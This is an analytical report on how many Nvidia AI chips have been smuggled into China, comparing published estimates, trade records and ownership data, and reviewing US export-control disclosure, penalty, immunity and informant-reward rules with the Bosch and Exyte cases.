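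The police in Singapore can get local bank records, company files and phones without asking anyone abroad. Records of payments in Singapore dollars are especially valuable, since those payments may never pass through an American bank. But to know what a Singapore company should have in its warehouse, the police need the sales lists of Nvidia and the server builders, which the US government can get much more easily. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) says that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance". The two governments could therefore each have held records of one side of the same sales for over a year without comparing them.

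### Malaysia's export records

Malaysia may have the records that matter most for the missing 50,000. Its trade ministry said in 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations, but by November 2026 the government was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported AI hardware. Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips since July 2025, so there should be a permit on record for any lawful re-export of those chips after that date.

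Investigators can look for earlier or falsely described shipments in freight records. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers, weighing more than 600 tonnes in total. Smugglers could have reduced the weight by removing the chips from the servers, and could have split the load among many flights and exporters. They would still have needed hundreds of pallets or a long series of smaller consignments, and airlines and freight forwarders would have billed somebody for them. If Malaysian officials search the cargo records for the months after each large import and find nothing on that scale, storage or double counting becomes a more likely explanation.

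## How much of the trade do the records miss?

Malaysian freight records might one day settle the Megaspeed case, but an estimate of the whole trade also has to include deals that no investigator has noticed. The most detailed public estimate is in the Epoch AI report *Diversion and resale*, published in April 2026. It lists alleged diversions of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates that 660,000 had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that interval's width comes from a guess about what share of the trade has been detected.

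### The alleged diversions

Epoch AI collected twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, using indictments and news reports, and left out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Five dealers and couriers interviewed by journalists | 9,300 | 9,200 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
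| Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor | 3,800 | 3,500 |
| Published total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the total, and both entries are uncertain. The Megaspeed entry is the difference between imports and Nvidia's count, and some or all of those chips may never have left Southeast Asia. The Super Micro entry covers everything Company-1 bought, but the amount prosecutors specifically say went to China is about a fifth of that. The entry also implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-chip server, which is probably too low, so the true number of chips is likely lower.

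The Hao Global entry is much better supported. It counts 1,776 chips that investigators believe reached China, based on the plea agreement. The company's payments suggest a somewhat higher total of 2,200, but the two figures are close enough to support each other.

### The detection rate

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI first reduces the alleged amount, because some allegations will turn out to be false or exaggerated, and then divides by the share of smuggling that has come to light:

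total = alleged amount × accuracy ÷ detection rate

The central assumption for accuracy is 80%. With the full 282,000 as the alleged amount, the result depends heavily on the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 |
| 10% | 2,256,000 |

The published median for diversion is only 530,000, even though Epoch AI's central detection rate is about 25%. The median is lower than that rate would suggest mainly because the model discounts individual cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers reached China. The lower figure reflects a passage in the indictment alleging that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. For Megaspeed, the model uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips.

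If we take the midpoint of each range, Super Micro contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed about 55,000. Adding the other cases brings the alleged total to about 191,000, down from 282,000, and the formula then gives 611,000 instead of 902,000. The result would be lower still if some chips in the smaller cases never arrived.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note, with nearly the same median. The choice makes little difference to the central estimate, but it affects how low the total could be. The diversion estimate on its own has a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, which fits poorly with Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000. If the distribution has roughly the usual skewed (lognormal) shape, the diversion model implies about a one-in-five chance that the total is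 below 300,000.

The 25% figure is based partly on detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also leaves financial records. It adds that catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals, so it is easier to detect smuggling than to stop a shipment in transit. The ALX case suggests that a single seized phone can be enough to reveal those earlier deals.

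There are also reasons to think the rate is lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. As of May 2024, BIS reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. Researchers have traced Western chips in Russian weapons partly because Ukrainian soldiers recovered the weapons and opened them up, but nobody can do that with a Chinese data centre.

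A single detection rate for the whole trade is probably wrong. A scheme that moves tens of thousands of chips needs warehouses, large payments and many people, so it should be easier to notice than a dealer who moves fifty. Suppose investigators and journalists have found two-thirds of the trade that goes through very large schemes but only a tenth of the rest. If Super Micro and Megaspeed are the large schemes and are counted in full, the total is about 540,000 H100-equivalents, with over 40% of it in small deals that hardly appear in Epoch AI's table. These rates are invented, but they show that the hidden part of the trade may look quite different from the known part.

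New cases are also hard to interpret. The Earthmade charges came out in October 2026, too late for the table, and concern perhaps 8,500 chips. Adding these at a 25% detection rate and 80% accuracy raises the estimated total by about 27,000, because the formula scales up every discovery to account for chips that remain hidden. But the case could also mean that investigators had known about more of the trade than the public did, in which case the total should stay the same and the detection rate should go up. Disclosures under an amnesty would be hard to interpret for the same reason.

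### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI based a second estimate on press reports about dealers in China, who can sell the chips legally, so many advertise. According to Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and contacted 25. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

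The model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Typical values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that around 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and that end users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 144,000. The full simulation gives a higher total because a few very large dealers can add a lot to it.

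For 2025, Epoch AI assumed a higher maximum for each dealer's sales during the months when Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* had reported more than $1 billion of sales in about three months. One dealer, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. A distributor said there was no shortage of chips.

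This approach gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. It doesn't depend on the detection rate, but it could overcount. Dealers have a motive to exaggerate their sales to potential customers, and they may mistake journalists for customers. Dealers may also sell to each other. If a chip passes through three dealers on its way to a user, adding up their sales counts it three times.

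Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from both, with more weight on diversion. The resulting interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than the resale interval and starts higher than either original interval, because unusually low draws from the two models rarely coincide. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were independent, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the servers in the Financial Times report may have been the ones in the Super Micro indictment. Treating each model as equally likely to be right, instead of averaging them, would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

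### Three estimates that share their data

CNAS had earlier given a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, though it thought the true number could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its model has two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, place large orders with server builders and send part of what they buy on to China.

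CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Among listings that gave a stock figure, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to all the listings gives about 98,000 chips. CNAS warns that some of the listings are probably fake and that the largest deals would never appear on such sites. Two dealers could also be advertising the same stock.

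In October 2023, the CNAS researchers gave a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Less than two years later, their median estimate was eleven times as high, mainly because newspapers had found dealers with orders for hundreds or thousands of chips.

A third estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The article uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and adds a new simulation for 2025. Epoch AI dates the article to April 2025, but the article discusses the Super Micro charges, which became public in March 2026.

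| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 140,000 | 140,000, from CNAS | 169,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | None | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | None | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval for both years | None | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes, so its average chip converts to more H100-equivalents. The two also convert chips differently for 2024. ChinaTalk treats CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI converts nearly the same number to 103,000, because CNAS assumed that many were A100s.

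ChinaTalk's interval also looks too wide for its own method. Its low end is almost exactly the sum of the two years' low ends, and its high end is almost exactly the sum of their high ends. Adding them this way would be right only if both years were certain to be low together or high together.

The similarity of the three medians is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because the estimates share so much of their evidence. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS, and Epoch AI's count of sellers follows the CNAS model. All three rely on many of the same newspaper reports, and the main author of each earlier estimate commented on Epoch AI's. One new report can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, after the Super Micro news.

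As a more independent check, ChinaTalk mentions a colleague's estimate of China's total computing power, based on the needs of its AI models. The estimate was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as ChinaTalk got by counting chips. However, Chinese companies rent about a million of these abroad, and smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the total. The check is too coarse to reveal much about smuggling, since doubling the smuggled amount would raise the total to about 3.3 million, well inside ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

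Trade statistics are more useful here because they don't depend on what dealers tell journalists. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of trade between the two countries. According to the summary in its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 85,000 chips.

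Customs statistics from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, goods that pass through a free trade zone may never count as Malaysian exports. Some of the servers may also have contained no controlled chips. But a gap this large is consistent with large-scale smuggling, because a smuggler has reason to hide the shipment from Malaysian customs, while an importer in China has much less to fear. We can't add the 85,000 chips to the other estimates, since some of them could be chips that Megaspeed or Company-1 bought.

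### Nvidia's position

For years Nvidia said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. After the Super Micro indictment, it argued instead that smuggling doesn't pay. A spokesperson called it "a losing proposition across the board", because enforcement works well and Nvidia gives smuggled systems no service or support, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. By October 2026 the company was calling smuggled chips "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Jensen Huang, who was no longer chief executive by then, has since admitted that smugglers took Nvidia chips into China, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

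The remaining disagreement is about scale. Nvidia has a point, because Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which is small relative to Nvidia's sales and the global supply of chips. But it would be roughly a third of the computing power in China, which is what the export controls exist to limit. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so this isn't an independent opinion.

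The argument about support is harder to judge. Large clusters do break down, and ChinaTalk is unsure how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair them. If they can't, counting chips overstates what China gained. But buyers kept paying high prices for smuggled chips, and they would presumably have stopped if the chips were useless. Leland Miller, a member of a US congressional commission on China, told Axios that smuggling on this scale would not happen unless Chinese companies were desperate for advanced chips.

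Nvidia's earlier denials are weak evidence that little smuggling took place. CNAS points out that US law gives companies a reason to do only minimal checking, since criminal liability requires a wilful violation. A supplier can truthfully say it has no evidence of diversion because it never looked.

That month, 15 national security and AI policy specialists wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to buyers after seeing evidence of smuggling, or had deliberately avoided finding out. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, organised the letter. An investigation could uncover Nvidia's internal records on suspicious customers, which would make it much easier to estimate how many cases outsiders have missed.

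### Owners of the world's chips

Another way to look for missing chips is to start with all of them and subtract those with a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to verify international AI agreements, does this with Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. It reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, and that another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to everybody else. It concludes that on the order of a million chips are unaccounted for. The study calls these units chips, but the totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

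The other 4.5 million shouldn't be read as smuggled. Of these, 1.12 million are chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels, including chips made by Huawei. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately. The remaining 3.36 million are in its "Other" category, which consists largely of ordinary owners that it doesn't list individually, such as smaller cloud companies, national AI projects, businesses and research laboratories. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centres in use. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it could account for a quarter of the category.

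On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a bookkeeping error in its data. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from "Other", which inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for. It is unclear whether their figures include the correction.

Chips with a known owner may also have been diverted. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners mostly from the sales figures of Nvidia and other chipmakers, analysts' estimates and news reports, and doesn't track serial numbers. Company-1 owned on paper the servers that it allegedly sent to China, so an estimate based on sales would have put them in Southeast Asia. Many of the smuggled chips are therefore probably in "Other", where 660,000 would be about a fifth of the category. The ownership data doesn't distinguish them from the other chips there.

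Knowing who owns the chips doesn't show where they are either. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the world total to specific buildings. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre of about 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above. Everything that Hao Global allegedly got into China would fit in a building too small to stand out in satellite images.

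The world total has also grown quickly since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A stock of 20.2 million chips is consistent with the end of 2025, so by December 2026 a much larger number of newer chips has been sold.

### The missing records

The last sale inside China is the biggest gap. Records of it usually exist, because a dealer who sells openly has an invoice and often a tax record, as the leaked Sharetronic invoices show. But CNAS reports that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments limit what BIS can investigate there. If a Chinese company arranged the smuggling itself, there may be no open sale for a journalist to find, only a transfer between a front company and its owner.

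Cash deals may leave no bank record. They are practical mainly for small lots, like the six chips that a college student handled in one of Epoch AI's cases. Each one adds little to the total, but there could be thousands, and the only record of a deal may be a chat message or what the two people remember.

Some records are false or no longer exist. In June 2026, Malaysian customs found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as computer parts, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). If officers hadn't opened the boxes, the surviving declaration would have shown only computer parts. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee describes journalists' interviews with eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024, each of which had evidence of completed deals worth more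 than $100 million. Those networks evidently still had records then, but they have strong reasons to destroy them. From October 2027, even honest exporters may begin to throw away their files on the earliest sales.

Chips can also move again after the last sale that a trace covers. A Chinese dealer may sell a server to a company that uses it for a year and then resells it, or somebody may remove its eight chips and sell them to different buyers. An invoice from 2024 is still good evidence of who bought the server then, but to find the chips today, an investigator would also need records of every later sale, or a repair claim, an inspection or a person who knows where they went.

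## What does a trader gain or lose today by handing over records?

A trader who sold chips into China may know where they went after the last invoice. But if he tells the US government, he may be giving it the evidence to convict him, and a wilful export violation carries up to 20 years in prison. US law offers several kinds of leniency in return for disclosure, but they suit a large company that made a mistake much better than a smuggler who changed the labels.

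### Disclosure to BIS

BIS's *Part 764* contains the rules for voluntary self-disclosure. Someone who thinks he has committed a significant violation sends the bureau a short notice and then has 180 days to submit a full account. The account must include the names and addresses of everyone involved, in any country, and supporting documents such as purchase orders, invoices, end-user statements, packing lists, waybills and letters. These are most of the records investigators need to establish a chain of custody. An amnesty could hardly require more, so it would have to differ mainly in what it promised traders in return.

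BIS promises little to a trader who hands over records. Disclosure counts in the trader's favour, but BIS alone decides how much, and other facts can outweigh it. BIS can also refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. It would then tell prosecutors that the trader had come forward, and they would decide whether that mattered.

To earn credit, the disclosure must also arrive before a US agency has both learned substantially the same thing from another source and begun an inquiry. A trader usually can't find out whether that has happened. Because every account must name the other participants, the first trader in a chain to come forward may prevent everyone else in it from earning credit.

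The size of the discount depends on whether BIS considers a case "egregious" (particularly serious). Under BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, officials look mainly at whether the offender acted wilfully or recklessly, how much he knew, and how much he harmed the aims of the controls. The table shows the highest starting penalty in each situation for the invented Malaysian reseller from earlier, which bought 136 servers for $300,000 each and sold them to a Hong Kong company for $48.96 million. BIS then adjusts the starting figure down, or up to the legal maximum of about $98 million.

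| | Reseller disclosed | Reseller did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $24.5 million | $49.0 million |
| Egregious | $49.0 million | $97.9 million |

The reseller's gross profit was $8.16 million. BIS would probably call the case egregious because the reseller had used a false end-user statement. Even if the reseller disclosed, it could owe six times its profit. If it stayed silent, it could have to pay twice that, but only if BIS found out and managed to collect the money from a company in Malaysia.

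The maximum starting penalty for large disclosed sales rose sharply in September 2024, when BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024) set the present system. The rule gives the example of a $100 million sale. If the exporter disclosed it and the case wasn't egregious, the old guidelines capped the starting penalty at $125,000. The cap is now $50 million. BIS argued that the old amounts were too small to deter anyone or to make companies spend money on compliance. That may be right, but the change also made disclosure more expensive for the large sales that would reveal the most.

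The same rule made it riskier to stay silent. If a firm discovers that it has committed a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it, BIS now treats that decision as an aggravating factor. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, had warned in January 2024 that such firms "risk incurring concrete costs", according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. A distributor that never looks for violations avoids this risk, but BIS can still punish it for recklessness if it ignored obvious warning signs.

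BIS also gives a firm credit for helping to investigate someone else, or for past tips that led to enforcement. A distributor that reports a suspicious reseller today might therefore get a lower penalty for its own violation next year. But the 2024 rule removed all the fixed percentage ranges for mitigating factors, so the distributor can't know how much lower.

These policies may have brought in more records. BIS's *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024) reports that in the year after the bureau announced the policies, significant disclosures rose by nearly 30% from the year before, and industry tips that gave investigators a usable lead rose by nearly 20%. However, the US had recently added the chip rules and strict controls on exports to Russia, so companies may simply have had more violations to report.

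### Traders who hold diverted goods

Disclosure has a more practical benefit for someone who can't sell a server because he has learned it was diverted. He can notify BIS and ask for permission to deal with it, whether or not he took part in the original violation. If he sends the server back to the United States, he only has to notify the bureau. For an honest reseller with $3 million of unsaleable machines, this could be a good reason to name his supplier. Permission doesn't excuse earlier violations, though, and a reseller who wants to send the servers to another country may still need a licence.

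BIS went further for goods in Libya after the US embargo ended in April 2004. It let people trade and service, without a licence, many less sensitive items that had been exported there illegally. In return, they had 90 days from first dealing with an item to report everything they knew about how it had arrived. Nobody who had taken part in the original export could use this rule. It could be a useful model for innocent holders of diverted chips, but it wouldn't help the smugglers, who know the most.

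### The Justice Department's policy

The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute a trader, so BIS can't promise that a trader will escape prosecution. On 10 March 2026, the department issued its first department-wide policy on corporate self-disclosure. According to the law firm Steptoe, the department confirmed on 30 March that the policy covers export controls.

Prosecutors will normally decline to charge a company if it discloses the offence voluntarily, cooperates fully and fixes what went wrong, and if there are no aggravating circumstances, such as especially serious harm or misconduct throughout the company. The company also has to give up its profits from the offence.

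A company with aggravating circumstances can still get a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors don't bring charges as long as the company meets certain terms. According to Steptoe, the department has also committed to fines at least 50% below the bottom of the usual range in these cases. The previous policy for national security offences offered a non-prosecution agreement as the normal outcome even without aggravating circumstances, so the new policy is more generous on paper.

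At first it was unclear whether prosecutors would apply the policy generously. Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van (2026), in *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures*, pointed out in April that the department had not explained how it would judge aggravating circumstances. It could therefore treat almost any export crime as too serious for leniency just because national security was involved. There were few precedents, because the earlier national security policies had led to only four public resolutions in ten years. In two of these, the organisation was largely the victim of fraud by its own employee.

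Companies also have to disclose to the right agency. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026) warn in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* that telling BIS alone generally earns no credit from the Justice Department, although prosecutors may make an exception for good-faith disclosures. A company that sent its invoices only to BIS could have its civil fine halved and then be prosecuted with the same invoices as evidence.

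### Bosch

The German engineering company Robert Bosch was the first to avoid prosecution in a national security case under the new policy. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two of its subsidiaries sold about $72 million of sensors and software to Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese technology company, without the necessary licences. Bosch had made the products outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule covered them. Other companies had asked Bosch whether the rule might apply, and its staff had wrongly concluded that it didn't.

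Bosch told both agencies about the sales before finishing its internal investigation. It disciplined the staff responsible and added 66 people to its trade compliance team. On 17 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute, on condition that Bosch give up its pre-tax profit of about $11.4 million. BIS found 109 violations and imposed a penalty of $36,184,680, half the value of the exports. Part of the $11.4 million counts towards that penalty.

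Without the disclosure, the starting penalty could have been as high as $72 million, and Bosch might also have faced a criminal case. Disclosure was probably worthwhile for a company with a worldwide business to protect. But the BIS penalty alone was more than three times what Bosch had earned from the sales. A small trading company that had made similar sales might go bankrupt if it disclosed them.

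The case is weak evidence about how prosecutors would treat a smuggler. An export violation is a crime only if it is wilful, and the department's letter recorded Bosch's view that its mistakes weren't wilful. If Bosch was right, prosecutors gave up a case they would probably have lost. Miller & Chevalier's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First-Ever Corporate Declination* adds that the decision not to prosecute doesn't protect individuals, and that prosecutors can reopen the investigation if new information changes their assessment.

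A firm that has just discovered a suspicious chip sale shouldn't wait until it has traced every server before contacting the authorities. Bosch got full credit for a disclosure it made partway through its investigation, and waiting gives someone else time to report the sale first.

### Exyte

Exyte, another German company, fared worse. In 2021 and 2022, its Shanghai subsidiary was involved in 13 transfers of equipment to SMIC Beijing, a blacklisted Chinese chipmaker. The 884 items included flowmeters and pressure transmitters, all in the category with the lightest export controls. The subsidiary allegedly knew who the customer was but didn't realise that the transfers needed a licence. Exyte investigated and voluntarily disclosed the transfers, but BIS still imposed a penalty of $1.5 million on transactions worth about $2.8 million, according to the law firm Troutman.

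Troutman compares the case with two others from 2024 in which companies disclosed their violations and still had to pay. The percentages are calculated from the reported sums.

| Company | Goods | Value | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | Semiconductor wafers for a blacklisted Chinese company | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% |
| Integra Technologies | Transistors and related products for Russia | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
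| Exyte | Factory equipment for SMIC Beijing | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 54% |
| Bosch | Sensors and software for Huawei | $72 million | $36.2 million | 50% |

The maximum starting penalty for a disclosed case that isn't egregious is half the transaction value, and Exyte's penalty was slightly higher. BIS may have adjusted the starting penalty upwards or judged the case egregious. Either way, a firm can't count on fairly harmless goods or an innocent mistake to keep its penalty small.

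BIS has said that nearly all disclosures end with a warning letter or no action, so these cases aren't typical. But the companies that had to pay had supplied sensitive customers, as anyone who sent AI chips to China may have done. The chips are also much more sensitive than flowmeters. A distributor that discovers such a sale should probably plan for a penalty of around half the sale's value, though the GlobalFoundries case shows that it could be far less.

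Troutman worries that firms will deal with violations internally if BIS gets tougher on those that disclose. A firm that stayed silent would be gambling that nobody else reports the sale. It would also need to keep its findings secret, because an internal memo about the violation could later prove that it chose not to disclose.

### Why most chip diverters don't qualify

Bosch and Exyte were established companies that said they had misunderstood the rules. The people in the chip cases allegedly used false end-user statements, fake labels and dummy servers. If they did, BIS would have good reason to call their cases egregious, and prosecutors could find aggravating circumstances. They could still disclose but would gain much less from it.

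The Justice Department's policy is also for companies, and Bosch's letter gave no protection to individuals. A shell company gains little from avoiding prosecution if its owner can still go to prison. BIS accepts disclosures from individuals, but an employee who secretly copies his firm's invoices for the bureau hasn't made a disclosure on the firm's behalf, because senior management has to authorise one. The owner of a two-person company can authorise it himself, but he would be naming himself as the offender.

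A shell company also has little to lose by staying silent. It might never pay a large fine, so halving the fine gives it little reason to come forward. The company would find it even harder to "fix what went wrong" when diversion was its main business.

Disclosure can create a new risk for traders abroad. A dealer in Shenzhen who sends in a signed account of his sales gives prosecutors a case they can use whenever he visits a country that might extradite him. A distributor in Singapore that wants to keep buying from Nvidia or Super Micro has different incentives.

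Many of the known diverters are too late to make a disclosure that BIS would count as voluntary. They can still get credit for cooperating, and the penalty guidelines mention overseas records as something a cooperative firm might hand over.

The existing policies are most useful to companies near the edge of a diversion scheme, such as a distributor that missed warning signs or a server builder whose employee deceived it. These companies' records could show who first bought the machines, but are less likely to cover the later sales in Hong Kong or mainland China.

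### Guilty pleas and cooperation

A trader who has knowingly broken the law usually has to negotiate with prosecutors. In a plea agreement, he admits some offences, and prosecutors may drop other charges or recommend a lighter sentence. They can also require him to hand over records and testify against others. Sun accepted such terms in the Super Micro case. Hsu, who pleaded guilty in Operation Gatekeeper, could also be a valuable witness, whether or not his agreement requires him to cooperate.

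Under the federal sentencing guidelines, prosecutors can ask for a shorter sentence if a defendant has given substantial help in investigating or prosecuting someone else, and the judge decides how much shorter. If the help comes after sentencing, prosecutors can ask the judge to reduce the sentence, normally within a year. This gives a broker good reason to name a larger buyer, but he has to plead guilty before he knows exactly what he will get in return.

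Under its guidelines, BIS may treat a guilty plea as a sign that the offender accepts responsibility, and it may reduce the civil penalty when a court has already punished him heavily. But a conviction can lead BIS to ban him from exporting American goods, which could end a trader's career.

A trader who cooperates after an arrest may reveal only part of what they know, since prosecutors don't need to identify the end user. An investigator who wanted the full chain of custody would have to persuade prosecutors to ask about it, preferably before the sentence is final, because the defendant has less reason to help afterwards.

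### Immunity

Before a trader signs anything, his lawyer will want to know what prosecutors can do with the information he gives them. Suppose he tells them the number of a Hong Kong company's bank account, and the bank's records then prove his part in a sale. Whether prosecutors can use those records against him depends on what they promised him.

| Promise | Can prosecutors still charge him over the sale? | Can they use the bank records against him? |
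|---|---|---|
| Immunity from prosecution for the sale | No | No, not for that sale |
| Immunity from use of his evidence, under a court order | Yes, if they have independent evidence | No, unless they would rely on a copy obtained independently of him |
| A typical interview agreement before a plea | Yes | Usually yes |

Immunity from prosecution is the safest outcome for a trader. Prosecutors can offer it in an agreement, but they then can't punish him, even if his part turns out to be serious. So they have reason to offer it mainly to minor participants who can help convict more important ones.

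Under federal law, a court can also order a witness to testify and bar the government from using his testimony, or anything it learns from it, against him in a criminal case. The Supreme Court upheld this in Kastigar v. United States (1972) and required prosecutors to prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. Prosecutors could still use bank records they had obtained a month before the trader testified. A witness who lies under such an order can still face prosecution for lying.

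An interview agreement usually offers much less. Prosecutors promise not to quote a trader's statements in their main case but keep the right to follow up leads. This may be nearly worthless to a chip trader, because the value of his information is that investigators learn from it which banks and carriers to ask.

Immunity can cover documents as well as speech. Webster Hubbell, a former senior Justice Department official, handed over 13,120 pages of records under an immunity order, and prosecutors used them to build a tax and fraud case against him. In United States v. Hubbell (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against the prosecutors because they had relied on his work in finding and producing the records.

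But companies have no right to withhold evidence because it incriminates them. In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Supreme Court held that even a company's only shareholder must produce its records when a grand jury demands them. Prosecutors can therefore get an American reseller's invoices without offering immunity, if they know the company exists and the invoices still exist. The trader's bargaining power comes from what prosecutors can't easily get, such as records hidden abroad or an explanation of which invoices are false.

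A US immunity order applies only to criminal cases, so BIS could still seek a civil penalty. It also does not stop prosecutors in Singapore or Taiwan from charging the trader under their own laws. A trader who moved servers through three countries might need promises of immunity from all three before it was safe to tell the whole story.

### Rewards for informants

Congress has also considered paying people to report violations. The U.S. Senate passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* on 20 May 2026, by unanimous consent according to Bill Sponsor. The act would allow the Commerce Department to pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects because of their information. A penalty the size of Bosch's could bring an informant $3.6 million to $10.9 million.

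Informants wouldn't have to be US citizens, so a warehouse manager in Malaysia could apply. They could report anonymously through a lawyer, though the department could require their names before paying. It would have to decide within 60 days whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The bill would protect employees from retaliation, but an American court order to reinstate someone would be hard to enforce against a shell company in Hong Kong.

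The reward formula works better for tips about wealthy companies than for tips about smuggling rings, because if a shell company never pays its fine, there is nothing to share. The bill sets up a programme to reward tips that lead to fines or confiscated property, but its payment rules mention only fines. An informant whose tip led agents to $50 million worth of chips might therefore get nothing if nobody paid a fine.

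Someone who took part in the diversion might be able to collect a reward, because the chip bill doesn't expressly exclude participants, whereas the reward programme for securities violations bars anyone convicted of a related crime. The chip bill does bar people on certain US blacklists and many compliance staff and auditors. It also excludes information that the informant got "through any means that violates Federal or State criminal law".

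Officials might apply those words to a smuggler who learned about a deal by joining it. Or they might read them more narrowly, as covering theft and hacking, so that a broker could be paid for describing his own deal. One of the exceptions would allow payment if the informant reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation into the misconduct. A participant who reported dummy servers before a government inspection might qualify under that exception even if officials adopted the first reading.

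However, the bill would not give him immunity. To qualify for an award, he would have to submit his information under penalty of perjury, and the Commerce Department could share it with prosecutors and foreign police. For someone who had knowingly sold chips to China, the application could amount to a signed confession. He would be wise to negotiate immunity before applying, but prosecutors may not want to call a witness who has immunity and a financial stake in the result of the case.

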